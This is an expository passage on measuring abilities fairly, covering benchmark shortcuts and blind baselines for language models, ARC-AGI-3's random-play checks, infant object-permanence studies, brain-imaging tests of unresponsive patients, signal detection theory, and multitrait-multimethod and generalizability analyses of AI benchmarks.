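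Their method also shows that a benchmark can contain shortcuts even when a text-only model scores at chance. Before training, the text-only model scored about 25% both on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and on MMStar, a benchmark whose designers had selected questions that need the image. After training, it gained 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench, which contained shortcuts that the untrained model hadn't learned.

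A blind test, which withholds the video or image, can miss a shortcut because of how its prompt is worded. The Video-MME paper reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored under 15% on the benchmark's four-option questions when given only the text. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing, which should have been a warning. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) got 41.4% from the same model and attributes the difference to the prompt, because a slight change of wording can turn a refusal into an answer. Asadi and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Evaluators who want to know how much the text gives away should therefore try several prompts and take the higher scores seriously.

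Once a designer knows which questions a model can answer blind, they can delete them. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models got right without the image, which left only about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. Many of the removed questions must have been answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. On what was left of the microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is worse than guessing. The filter had removed all of GPT-5.1's lucky guesses, so whenever the model repeated a blind guess on the remaining questions, it was wrong. Asadi and colleagues advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

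Brown and colleagues checked their pruning of VSI-Bench against random deletion. They used hand-written filters to remove 54% of the questions, which widened the gap between one trained model's scores with and without vision from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4.

### A million random moves

Designers can check a game for cues that give the answer away by having a player with no understanding try it, even if the game has no question that could be shown only in part. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and must work out both the rules and the goal.

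ARC Prize reported in August 2025 that random search could beat some of the ARC-AGI-3 preview games. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), an agent making random moves solved six levels of the private preview games, while a baseline built on a language model solved five. Anyone who saw only the baseline's score might have concluded that the language model understood the games to some degree.

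For the full benchmark, a program plays each game at random. It should not beat any level in a run of up to 50,000 steps. In a second run of up to 1,000,000 steps, it must not beat any level after the first. The first level is a tutorial, and the designers accept that random play will sometimes pass it. Another million-step run covers all the levels and also checks for crashes and other bugs.

The designers also map the states a player can reach and the moves that connect them, then use the map to calculate or bound a random player's chance of winning. Their limit is 1 in 10,000, though it evidently doesn't apply to tutorials, since one tutorial level has a chance of 1 in 355. The map can reveal a chance of winning that the long runs miss. If each attempt at a level lasts 100 moves, a million moves allow 10,000 attempts. A random player who wins once in 10,000 attempts on average would still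 have a 37% chance of never winning during the run.

These checks rule out luck, but a player can also succeed by searching systematically, without understanding much. The graph-based agent recorded the states it had visited and favoured untried actions. It solved 19 levels across the six preview games, compared with nine for random moves. ARC-AGI-3's scoring discourages this kind of search. A player that needs ten times as many moves as the human baseline gets only 1% for the level.

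The foundation also made the private games deliberately unlike the public ones to test transfer. An earlier ARC test had given it reason to worry about familiarity. The puzzles in that test were grids of numbers standing for colours, and Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour names although the prompt had not supplied them. Its training data probably included many such puzzles.

### Whether the model took the shortcut

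Above-chance success on partial input shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a model used it when given the full question. In the 2018 studies, the classifier that saw only hypotheses was separate from the models that read both sentences, and those models could have learned to do the task properly.

Gururangan and colleagues divided the questions into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group of SNLI questions and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. They may be right, but the second group could be harder for other reasons, and 72.7% is a good score on questions that the classifier couldn't answer correctly from the clues.

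Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They took questions likely to contain clues and rewrote the premise to change the right answer, leaving the hypothesis the same. For example, one hypothesis had a little girl riding her ox in a desert, and they changed the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer. On the SNLI questions, the full model they tested gave the new answer 76–90% of the time for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% of the time for the sixth, from possibly true to definitely true. So the model used the premise, though the clues may still have affected some of its answers.

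Results for other models and datasets are less reassuring. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced one part of a question with the corresponding part of another question, chosen at random, and counted how often the model changed its answer. Reliance on shortcuts depended mainly on the dataset. As the researchers put more worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, it became more accurate but less sensitive to the swap, so its higher accuracy was not evidence that it was using the whole question.

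Replacing an input with a mismatched one is often a better test than deleting it, because a model may react to the strangeness of a missing input rather than to the loss of its content. A blank image, for example, mostly tests whether the model detects that a picture is there. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) compared the two methods in models judging material that includes images. Four proprietary models changed their verdict in 77% of cases when the image was blank and in 57% when it was mismatched. Four open models changed theirs more often with a mismatched image (41%) than with a blank one (24%).

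A model that gives the same answer with and without an image may still have used the image when it had one and guessed correctly when it didn't. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activity of two models to identify answers that did not depend on the image. But they had to label the training examples by comparing each model's answers with and without the image, so the classifiers inherit the same uncertainty.

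## Measuring ability without the usual response

A test can be free of give-away cues and still demand a response that the subject can't or won't give. An infant may be too clumsy to search for a toy, and a patient with a brain injury may be unable to move at all. Other subjects can respond but say "yes" to almost everything. Researchers have dealt with the first two problems by measuring a different response or recording brain activity, and with the third by estimating the bias and removing it mathematically.

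### Looking instead of reaching

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget wanted to know when infants develop object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. He hid toys under cloths. Infants younger than about nine months did not lift the cloth, although they could lift cloths and grasp toys. Piaget concluded that a hidden object no longer existed for them. But young infants may be unable to combine actions on two objects, moving the cloth to get the toy.

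Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman tested object permanence without requiring infants to reach (*Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, 1985). Infants watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest (habituation). The experimenters then put a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, it continued to the floor, through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, which suggests that they expected the hidden box to be there and to block the screen.

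*Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) checked whether infants might just find a full swing of the screen more interesting than a short one. Of 24 infants aged about four and a half months, half saw the events with the box and half saw the same screen movements without it. With the box, the infants looked at the full swing for 29.2 seconds on average and at the short one for 17.7. Without the box, the figures were 15.1 and 16.2 seconds. To guard against the kind of cue that helped Clever Hans, Baillargeon asked the parents to close their eyes during the test trials, and the observers who timed the infants' looks could not see the screen.

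The results for younger infants were less clear. Baillargeon tested 40 infants aged between three and a half and four months, 20 of them with the box, and found no overall difference in looking time. She then noticed that the infants who had habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event than the possible one (23.8 seconds against 14.7), while the slow habituators did not (23.5 against 27.7). Dividing a group after seeing the results can easily produce a difference by chance. But Baillargeon divided another 24 infants in the same way, using a Mr. Potato Head toy instead of the box, and the quick habituators again looked longer at the impossible event (22.0 seconds against 14.2). The slow habituators may not have understood that the object was still there, but they were also fussier during the test, and Baillargeon suggests that they may have been tired or bored after looking for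 longer during habituation.

### What a long look means

Infants sometimes look longer at new things and sometimes at familiar ones, especially familiar ones they have not finished taking in. In the drawbridge test, the impossible event repeated the full swing that the infants had seen during habituation, while the possible event had a new, shorter swing. In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) argued that the infants may have looked longer at the impossible event only because they preferred the familiar movement.

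To separate familiarity from impossibility, they habituated three groups of 12 infants to three different events, then showed every infant the same four events. If an impossible event surprises infants, they should look at it longer than its familiarity or novelty would predict. The table gives the average looking times in seconds.

| Habituated to | Full swing, no block | Short swing, block (possible) | Full swing, block (impossible) | Short swing, no block |
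|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full swing, no block | 11.0 | 18.7 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| Short swing, block | 20.4 | 10.4 | 18.9 | 16.4 |
| Full swing, block (impossible) | 13.3 | 17.6 | 12.1 | 20.1 |

In every group, the infants looked least at the event they had already seen and most at the one in which both the swing and the block had changed. After Bogartz and colleagues accounted for these changes, whether an event was impossible had no detectable effect on how long the infants looked. In the first row, which repeats the original drawbridge procedure, the infants looked longer at the possible event, but not reliably.

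These infants mostly preferred novelty, so Bogartz and colleagues had to suppose that the infants in the 1985 study mostly preferred familiarity. A second experiment makes that more plausible. They showed 52 infants the screen either three or seven times before the test, and those who saw it three times were more likely to prefer the familiar swing.

However, a preference for the familiar swing does not easily explain Baillargeon's control group. Those infants had habituated to the same full swing, and without the box they showed no preference for it. Her two groups of 12 may by chance have contained different mixes of infants, but chance could also have affected the later study, which had 12 infants per group and showed each infant every test event only once. Together, the two studies do not settle whether five-month-olds know that the box is still there. Bogartz and colleagues also cite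 evidence that trouble coordinating actions probably does not fully explain why infants fail to reach for hidden objects. If so, Piaget's test may have been less misleading than its critics thought.

### Repeating infant experiments in many laboratories

Small samples are a general problem in infant research. ManyBabies, a consortium of more than 800 researchers, repeats experiments in many laboratories at once. Its first four projects did not include the drawbridge experiment, but their results bear on how far to trust a striking finding from a dozen or so infants. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first project, in 67 laboratories, confirmed that infants prefer the high-pitched, melodic speech that adults often use with babies. The results of the next three were null or the opposite of what the researchers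 had predicted.

One of the three concerned a well-known 1999 experiment in which seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga". They then heard new syllables, some in the same pattern and some in a different one, such as "wo fe fe". In the first version, 15 of 16 infants listened longer to the different pattern, apparently because they had learned an abstract rule. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 650 infants aged five to 12 months from 30 laboratories. On the first test trial, the infants looked for 7.3 seconds while the same pattern played and 7.7 seconds while the different one played. On the last trial, they looked for 5.3 and 4.9 seconds. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small effect, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about 30 to 1.

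This is strong evidence that the 1999 result is not robust. It is weaker evidence that infants can't learn such rules, because an infant may notice a change of pattern and not care. If some infants look longer at the familiar pattern and others at the new one, these preferences could also cancel out in the average. The *ManyBabies 5* team is investigating what makes infants switch from one preference to the other.

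Going back to reaching may not help. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) describes another of the consortium's projects, in which infants chose by hand between a character that had helped another up a hill and one that had got in its way. Earlier work had found that infants prefer the helper, but this project, with 37 laboratories, found evidence against this preference.

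Even when a looking-time effect is real, it may reveal little about any one child. McMillan and colleagues warn that many infant measures are inconsistent from one occasion to the next. Testing more infants gives a more precise group average, but it does not make each infant's measurement more reliable. A looking-time study might therefore show that five-month-olds generally understand something, but not whether a particular five-month-old does.

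### Following commands without moving

To test whether a patient with a severe brain injury is aware, doctors usually ask the patient to do something, such as move a hand. A patient who understands but can't move will fail, just like one who doesn't understand. Researchers can instead ask the patient to imagine an action, then check whether the corresponding brain activity occurs.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen in the brain. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* describes one fMRI test in which a patient in the scanner hears instructions to imagine playing tennis or visiting home. The investigators then compare the patient's brain responses with those of healthy volunteers. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, allows similar tests at the bedside.

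*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results for 353 adults from six centres. Examiners who did not know the fMRI or EEG results assessed each patient's behaviour on a standard scale. Within a week of that assessment, each patient was also given commands during fMRI, EEG or both. The commands included "imagine playing tennis", "imagine opening and closing your hand" and "open and close your hand", and some patients had to tell sights or sounds apart.

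The centres automated the scoring so that nobody's hopes for a patient could influence it. For fMRI, the software looked for activity above a statistical threshold in brain regions the investigators had chosen beforehand. For EEG, it either compared the power of the signal at each electrode or used a machine-learning algorithm. Both the fMRI analysis and the electrode comparison corrected for the number of places examined, because searching many places will produce some apparent responses by chance.

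Of the 241 patients who showed no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded on fMRI or EEG. Researchers call this condition *cognitive motor dissociation*. The centres did not recruit a representative sample, so the 25% is not an estimate for all such patients. The rate varied from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, possibly because the centres differed in their tasks, analyses and patients.

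A negative result is weak evidence that a patient cannot follow commands. The other 112 patients had followed commands or spoken intelligibly at the bedside, yet only 43 of them (38%) responded on fMRI or EEG. Even among healthy volunteers, only 70–100% responded in the centres' earlier studies. Bodien and colleagues suggest several reasons. The patient does not have to move but has to keep up a mental task for minutes, which may take more memory, attention and persistence than moving a hand once. The analyses use strict criteria to avoid false positives, and a patient's alertness can change between sessions.

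Suppose the tests also detected only 38% of the silent patients who could follow commands, and never gave a false positive. The 60 detected patients would then imply that about 156 of the 241, or 65%, could follow commands. The true figure could be very different, because silent patients may be easier or harder to detect than responsive ones. But the calculation shows that many of the patients who tested negative could be able to follow commands.

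Positive results are more informative, but when patients had both tests, fMRI and EEG agreed barely more often than chance. Each test may miss many capable patients, a patient may be alert for one test and not the other, or some of the positives may be flukes. Bodien and colleagues think flukes are unlikely because the response has to be sustained, and they treat a positive result as specific evidence that the patient followed the command. A positive result can affect decisions about care, including whether to withdraw life support, so it would be a serious mistake to treat a negative result as proof that a patient is unaware.

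### Separating sensitivity from a habit of saying yes

Response bias can distort the results of a memory test. Suppose a researcher gives people a list of 100 words to study, then mixes those words with 100 new ones and asks whether each word was on the list. Someone who says "yes" every time will identify all the old words without remembering any of them. The researcher therefore needs both the *hit rate*, H, which is the proportion of old words that get a "yes", and the *false-alarm rate*, F, which is the proportion of new words that do.

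Signal detection theory combines these two numbers to separate sensitivity from bias. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that the theory treats each answer as a decision about uncertain evidence. Here the evidence is how familiar a word feels. Old words feel more familiar on average, but some new words feel familiar too, so the two distributions overlap. The person says "yes" whenever the feeling is stronger than some cut-off, the *criterion*. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. The criterion's position, c, measures bias:

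d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal (bell-shaped) curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5, z(0.31) is about −0.5 and z(0.93) is about 1.5.

We can see why the formulas work by measuring familiarity in standard deviations from the average new word and calling the cut-off k. The proportion of new words above the cut-off gives z(F) = −k. The average old word is d′ higher, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) leaves d′, wherever the person puts the cut-off. The second formula gives c = k − d′/2, which is how far the cut-off is above the midpoint between the two averages, so a negative c means a bias towards "yes".

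Two people take the memory test, with these results:

| | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 | 0 | 69% |
| Second person | 0.93 | 0.69 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 | −1 | 62% |

The first person correctly identifies 69 old words and 69 new ones, or 138 out of 200. The second correctly identifies 93 old words but only 31 new ones, or 124. They are equally good at telling old words from new, but the second says "yes" more readily. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate doesn't correct for this, since the first person still comes out ahead, by 0.38 to 0.24. Accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. If the test had 180 old words and 20 new ones, the second person would score about 87% and the first would still score 69%.

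The same method works with animals. LaMagna, Umino and Solessio (2024), in *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, trained seven mice to poke their noses into one hole if they saw a flash of light and into another if they didn't. The mice were rewarded for correct answers of either kind, and about half of the trials had no flash, so the researchers could measure the false-alarm rate. When they defined the faintest visible flash as the one that gave a d′ of 1, their estimates varied about sixfold between mice. A more conventional method, which corrects the hit rate for guessing, gave estimates that varied more than 13-fold and were strongly correlated with the animals' bias. Differences in the mice's willingness to report a flash therefore probably caused much of the apparent difference in their eyesight.

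### When d′ misleads

The claim that d′ is independent of bias rests on the assumptions that both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. To test either assumption, researchers need several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates from the same subject, each with the cut-off in a different place. They usually get these by asking how confident the subject is in each answer.

The second assumption often fails when subjects have to say whether something is present. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) analysed 11 datasets from people detecting faint images. The evidence varied about one and a half times as much when the image was there as when it wasn't. On average, d′ was 29–36% higher than a measure that allows for this difference, and the overestimate was larger for people who were reluctant to say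 "yes".

The error can give the same observer different scores depending on the cut-off. Miyoshi and colleagues calculate the results for an observer whose true sensitivity is 1.18 and whose evidence varies 1.5 times as much when the image is present as when it is absent. This observer gets a d′ of 1.33 with a strict cut-off and 0.67 with a lenient one. A weaker observer, with a true sensitivity of 0.39, can get a d′ of zero and appear unable to see the image.

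The alternative measure, d_a, divides the distance between the two averages by a standard deviation that combines both distributions. Miyoshi and colleagues estimated it from response times instead of confidence ratings, assuming that faster answers reflect stronger evidence. The two methods gave similar values, and response times could be useful with young children and animals, who can't easily report how sure they are.

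Researchers can often avoid the yes/no criterion by presenting an old word and a new word together and asking which is old. A general readiness to say "yes" no longer matters, and the proportion of correct choices measures sensitivity directly. Subjects may still favour one position, so the researcher has to counterbalance where the old word appears.

Small tests cause a more practical problem. If a subject says "yes" to all 20 old words, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. The hit rate then becomes 20.5/21, or about 0.98. With so few trials, the estimate of d′ depends noticeably on which remedy the researcher chooses.

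Evaluators of language models can read the probabilities a model assigns to "yes" and "no" as well as its stated answer, but they disagree about how strongly models are biased towards "yes". Signal detection theory can help measure this bias, but it does not remove other auxiliary demands. A subject that misunderstands the question or stops paying attention will distinguish the items less well, so its d′ will fall just as if it lacked the ability.

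## Estimating how much of a score comes from the format

Researchers have a formula for the bias that signal detection theory corrects, but not for how a score changes when a test moves from paper to a screen or from essays to multiple choice. They can still estimate the change by testing the same subjects in several formats and comparing the results. They can also rate how much of each ability each task requires, then work out which weakness best explains a subject's successes and failures.

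### Several abilities, several methods

Two reasoning tests may agree because both measure reasoning, or because both are multiple-choice and some people are good at that format. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way to distinguish these explanations. The researcher chooses at least two traits (the paper's word for whatever a test measures) and at least two methods, measures every trait by every method, and correlates all the scores. If the tests are good, measures of the same trait should correlate strongly even when the methods differ, and more strongly than measures of different traits do, even when those share a method.

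One of their examples comes from a 1937 study of drives in rats. Hunger and thirst are not abilities, but the comparison works the same way. The experimenter measured each drive with an obstruction box, where a rat has to cross an electrified grid to get what it wants, and with an activity wheel, which records how much the rat runs. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent each measure is.

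| | Hunger, box | Thirst, box | Hunger, wheel | Thirst, wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger, box | (0.58) | | | |
| Thirst, box | 0.54 | (not reported) | | |
| Hunger, wheel | 0.48 | 0.31 | (0.83) | |
| Thirst, wheel | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.87 | (0.92) |

Hunger in the box correlates 0.48 with hunger on the wheel, and the same correlation for thirst is 0.33. These should at least exceed the correlations between different drives on different apparatus, which are 0.31 and 0.35, but only the hunger correlation exceeds both. Neither exceeds the correlation between hunger and thirst on the same apparatus, which is a harder comparison, at 0.54 in the box and 0.87 on the wheel. On the wheel, a rat's hunger score predicts its thirst score about as well as a second thirst measurement would, so the wheel may mostly have measured how much each rat tended to run.

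Measurement error makes the wheel look better than it was. Unreliability lowers correlations, so researchers often correct a correlation by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. This raises the hunger correlation to 0.48/√(0.58 × 0.83), or about 0.69. The correlation between hunger and thirst on the wheel rises to 0.87/√(0.83 × 0.92), or almost exactly 1.

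The matrix doesn't explain why scores for different drives on different apparatus correlate at all. Hungry rats may also tend to be thirsty, or lively animals may score higher in both the box and the wheel. Campbell and Fiske thought researchers could perhaps hope only for relative evidence, meaning evidence that two measures of a trait share something beyond what their methods share.

A second example shows that how we interpret correlations between tests depends on which trait we want to measure. In 1936 the psychologist R. L. Thorndike compared a test of social intelligence with a test of general mental alertness. Each included subtests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The three social subtests correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another. Each correlated at least as well with the alertness subtest of the same kind (0.31 for memory, 0.48 for comprehension and 0.47 for vocabulary).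 These results are evidence against treating the social subtests as a measure of social intelligence. But a researcher who wants to measure comprehension, and regards social or abstract content as a difference of format, can take the 0.48 as modest evidence that both comprehension subtests measure it.

Later researchers tried to turn the matrix into a statistical model that would divide each score between trait and method. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the model closest to Campbell and Fiske's idea often fails to produce a usable solution, even on artificial data built to fit it. More constrained models are easier to estimate, but experts don't agree on which to use. Marsh and colleagues recommend estimating the correlations with measurement error removed, then testing Campbell and Fiske's comparisons on them directly. That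 seems sensible, since most researchers want to know the results of those comparisons.

### Splitting up the variance

Researchers can use generalizability theory to estimate how much the choice of format affects a score and how many formats a test needs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, explains that the theory measures how far a score from one set of conditions (here, formats) generalises to others that the researcher considers equally acceptable.

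Suppose that every subject answers questions in several formats. The researcher can then divide the differences between scores into three parts:

- The *subject* variance comes from some subjects doing better than others across all the formats.
- The *subject-by-format* variance comes from particular subjects doing unusually well or badly in particular formats, like Ana with a keyboard.
- The *residual* variance is everything else, including luck and the quirks of individual questions.

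The usual coefficient does not include any difficulty that a format adds equally for everyone. An evaluator who cares about the score itself, for instance because there is a pass mark, has to also count that difficulty as error.

For N questions divided equally among F formats, the generalizability coefficient is

subject variance / (subject variance + subject-by-format variance/F + residual variance/N).

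This is roughly the correlation we would expect between two tests of the same design that used different formats from the same pool.

Suppose the subject variance is 0.50, the subject-by-format variance is 0.30 and the residual variance is 2.0. A test with 100 questions in one format then has a coefficient of 0.50/(0.50 + 0.30 + 0.02), or 0.61. Spreading the same 100 questions evenly over four formats raises the coefficient to 0.50/(0.50 + 0.075 + 0.02), or 0.84. The residual term is 0.02 in both cases, so the whole gain comes from averaging over formats.

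Adding questions to the single-format test hardly helps, because its coefficient cannot exceed 0.50/0.80, or 0.625, however many questions it has. A test with eight questions, two in each of the four formats, would have a coefficient of 0.50/(0.50 + 0.075 + 0.25), or 0.61, about the same as the single-format test with 100.

An evaluator who uses only one format can't discover this problem. If the subjects take two 100-question tests in the same format, the expected correlation is (0.50 + 0.30)/(0.50 + 0.30 + 0.02), or 0.98. That looks excellent, but it includes the variance due to format, which now appears as differences in ability. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when several formats have something in common. If Ana's teacher used four formats that all required typing, Ana would do badly in all of them, and the calculation would count her slow typing as poor algebra.

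The researcher therefore has to decide which formats are acceptable alternatives before calculating anything. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study that varies whatever will vary in use, but warns that the resulting advice depends on the conditions the pilot included.

### Paper against computer

The simplest way to compare formats is to give people the same test on paper and on a computer. In *Equivalence of Computerized and Paper-and-Pencil Cognitive Ability Tests* (1993), Alan Mead and Fritz Drasgow combined 159 correlations between the two versions and corrected for measurement error. Of these, 123 came from "timed power" tests, which have a time limit but whose scores depend mainly on whether people can solve the problems. The estimated correlation for these tests was 0.97, so the two versions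 ranked people in almost the same order. The other 36 came from speeded tests, in which the questions are easy and the score depends on how many a person gets through. The estimated correlation for speeded tests was only 0.72.

The gap makes sense, because the time it takes to press a key or fill in a circle matters far more when each question takes a second or two. Speeded tests can still work on a computer, though. In *Equivalence of conventional and computer presentation of speed tests*, a study of clerical tests, people were much faster on the computer, but their scores still correlated highly with their paper scores, except on tests where the computer version had changed the task. The average of 0.72 may therefore combine good conversions with bad ones.

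Mead and Drasgow's 0.97 is good evidence that the two formats measure nearly the same ability, but it doesn't show that they are equally hard. Later evidence suggests that one is sometimes harder. Ben Backes and James Cowan (2019), in *Is the Pen Mightier Than the Keyboard?*, compared Massachusetts schools that gave a state test online with schools that gave it on paper. In the first year, taking the test online lowered scores by about 0.10 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in English. In the second year, the penalty was about a third as large in mathematics and half as large in English. Unfamiliarity with the online test probably explains some of the first-year gap. A school that offers paper to some students as an accommodation would need to know about any such penalty before comparing their scores with everyone else's.

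### Language models make an awkward sample

The statistics so far describe differences within a group of subjects, so estimating them requires a reasonably large and varied group. Psychologists can usually test hundreds of people, but there are far fewer language models, and many are closely related.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They sorted the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and checked whether benchmarks of the same concept ranked the models similarly. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks often correlated with each other as strongly as with benchmarks of their own kind. On tests of social bias, as with the rats on the wheel, a model's results for gender and race within one benchmark were more alike than its results for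 gender on two different benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues estimated how much a shared concept and a shared format each contributed to the similarity between two benchmarks' rankings. The benchmarks covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests). They were divided into three formats: multiple choice, free response marked by exact match, and free response graded by another language model. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

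These results are suggestive, but I wouldn't rely on the exact ratio. Campbell and Fiske's design requires measuring every trait with every method, and existing benchmarks don't cover every combination. For example, if most refusal tests use a language model as grader, it is hard to tell whether their scores correlate because of the grader or because they all measure refusal. Some models are also better than others at nearly everything, which raises the correlations between all kinds of ability tests. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for this.

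They also dropped four benchmarks where formatting seemed to have distorted the results. Model rankings on those benchmarks had an average correlation of only 0.25 with rankings from an earlier project, compared with 0.74 on ten others. But the two projects shared only three models. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can take only four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), so an average over four benchmarks is weak evidence. If formatting was the cause, removing these benchmarks will have made format look less important than it is.

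Ten versions of one model, trained on much the same data, may all have the same trouble with a format, so they provide little more evidence than one version would. Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models belonged to 31 families, allowed for this by resampling whole families when they calculated the uncertainty of their correlations.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applies generalizability theory to benchmarks judged by a language model. The judge replaces the format in the formula, since some systems may do better with one judge than with another. With a single judge, no number of questions could raise the coefficient above 0.60 on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, one judge would need 153 questions to match two judges with 30.

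The 0.60 limit depends on which judges count as acceptable. Anand included three of the nine judges only to show the effects of a weak judge, an old one and a duplicate. Without them, the limit rises to 0.80. Asking a judge which of two answers is better, instead of asking for a mark out of five, raised it to 0.99. But a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so the order needs counterbalancing.

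The subject variance is harder to estimate than the error. Anand tested 42 systems, but these were 14 models with three prompt set-ups each, and the uncertainty in the subject variance was larger than the estimate. Anand therefore prefers to report the smallest difference between two systems that a benchmark can reliably detect, which doesn't depend on the subject variance. For MT-Bench with 30 questions and one judge, this was 0.63 points on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with a median improvement of 0.28 in a sample of published papers.

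Shares of variance also depend on what the experimenter chose to vary. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, for example, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) attribute 1.5% of the explained variance in success to the harness and 41.4% to reasoning ability, but they compared only three models and two harnesses.

### Inferring a profile from one subject

An evaluator who can't assemble a good sample of subjects can instead give one subject many different tasks. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) developed such a method in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. They first write a *measurement layout*, a model of how the demands of a task combine with a subject's abilities to produce success or failure. They then use a computer to find the abilities that best explain the subject's results.

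Many tasks require several abilities at once, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. A layout represents this by multiplying together the probabilities for each ability. To get each probability, the evaluator subtracts the demand from the ability, which gives a margin m in logits, and applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−m). A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88 and a margin of −1 gives 0.27.

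Suppose an agent must infer where a reward has gone and remember the place while travelling there. Its reasoning ability is 2 logits above what the task demands, but its memory is 1 logit below. The predicted chance of success is 0.88 × 0.27, or 0.24. If the evaluator reduces the memory demand by 3 logits, for example by shortening the delay, the agent's memory is also 2 logits above the demand and the chance of success rises to 0.78. Reducing the reasoning demand by 3 logits instead would raise it only to 0.27.

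An evaluator could not tell from a single task which ability was weak. An agent with its memory 2 logits above the demand and its reasoning 1 below would also succeed 24% of the time. But when the evaluator reduces the memory demand by 3 logits, this agent's success rate rises only to 27%, while the other agent's rises to 78%. The method needs tasks whose demands vary separately, for the same reason that Bitterman changed one condition at a time.

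Burden and colleagues tried this in Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena where agents search for rewards in tasks modelled on animal experiments. They analysed how 68 agents from a 2019 competition performed on 69 simple tasks. The tasks varied in the reward's size, distance and direction from the agent. The layout included two abilities (navigation and vision), a bias towards left or right, and an allowance for noise.

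The profiles distinguish agents that an average score would group together. One entrant, which succeeded on 54% of the tasks, failed more often as rewards got smaller and further away, as expected from the layout. Another succeeded on 36%, but its failures were only weakly related to the tasks' demands, so the method estimated low abilities and more noise for it. The estimates were rough, however. The better agent's navigation ability was estimated at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 1.1.

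They hid a fifth of the tasks, inferred each profile from the rest and predicted the hidden results, repeating this 15 times. For agents with success rates between 20% and 70%, the profiles predicted better than the average score did. For agents that nearly always succeeded or failed, the average score left little room for improvement.

Nobody knew the true abilities of the competition agents, so Burden and colleagues also ran a test with 30 imaginary agents. One team simulated the agents' results on tests of object permanence. The other team tried to work out the agents' strengths and weaknesses from those results, without seeing their specifications. Its descriptions were right for about 75% of the agents. It did especially well with agents that understood hidden objects but had one other weakness, such as poor navigation. An ordinary score would wrongly suggest that these agents lacked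 object permanence.

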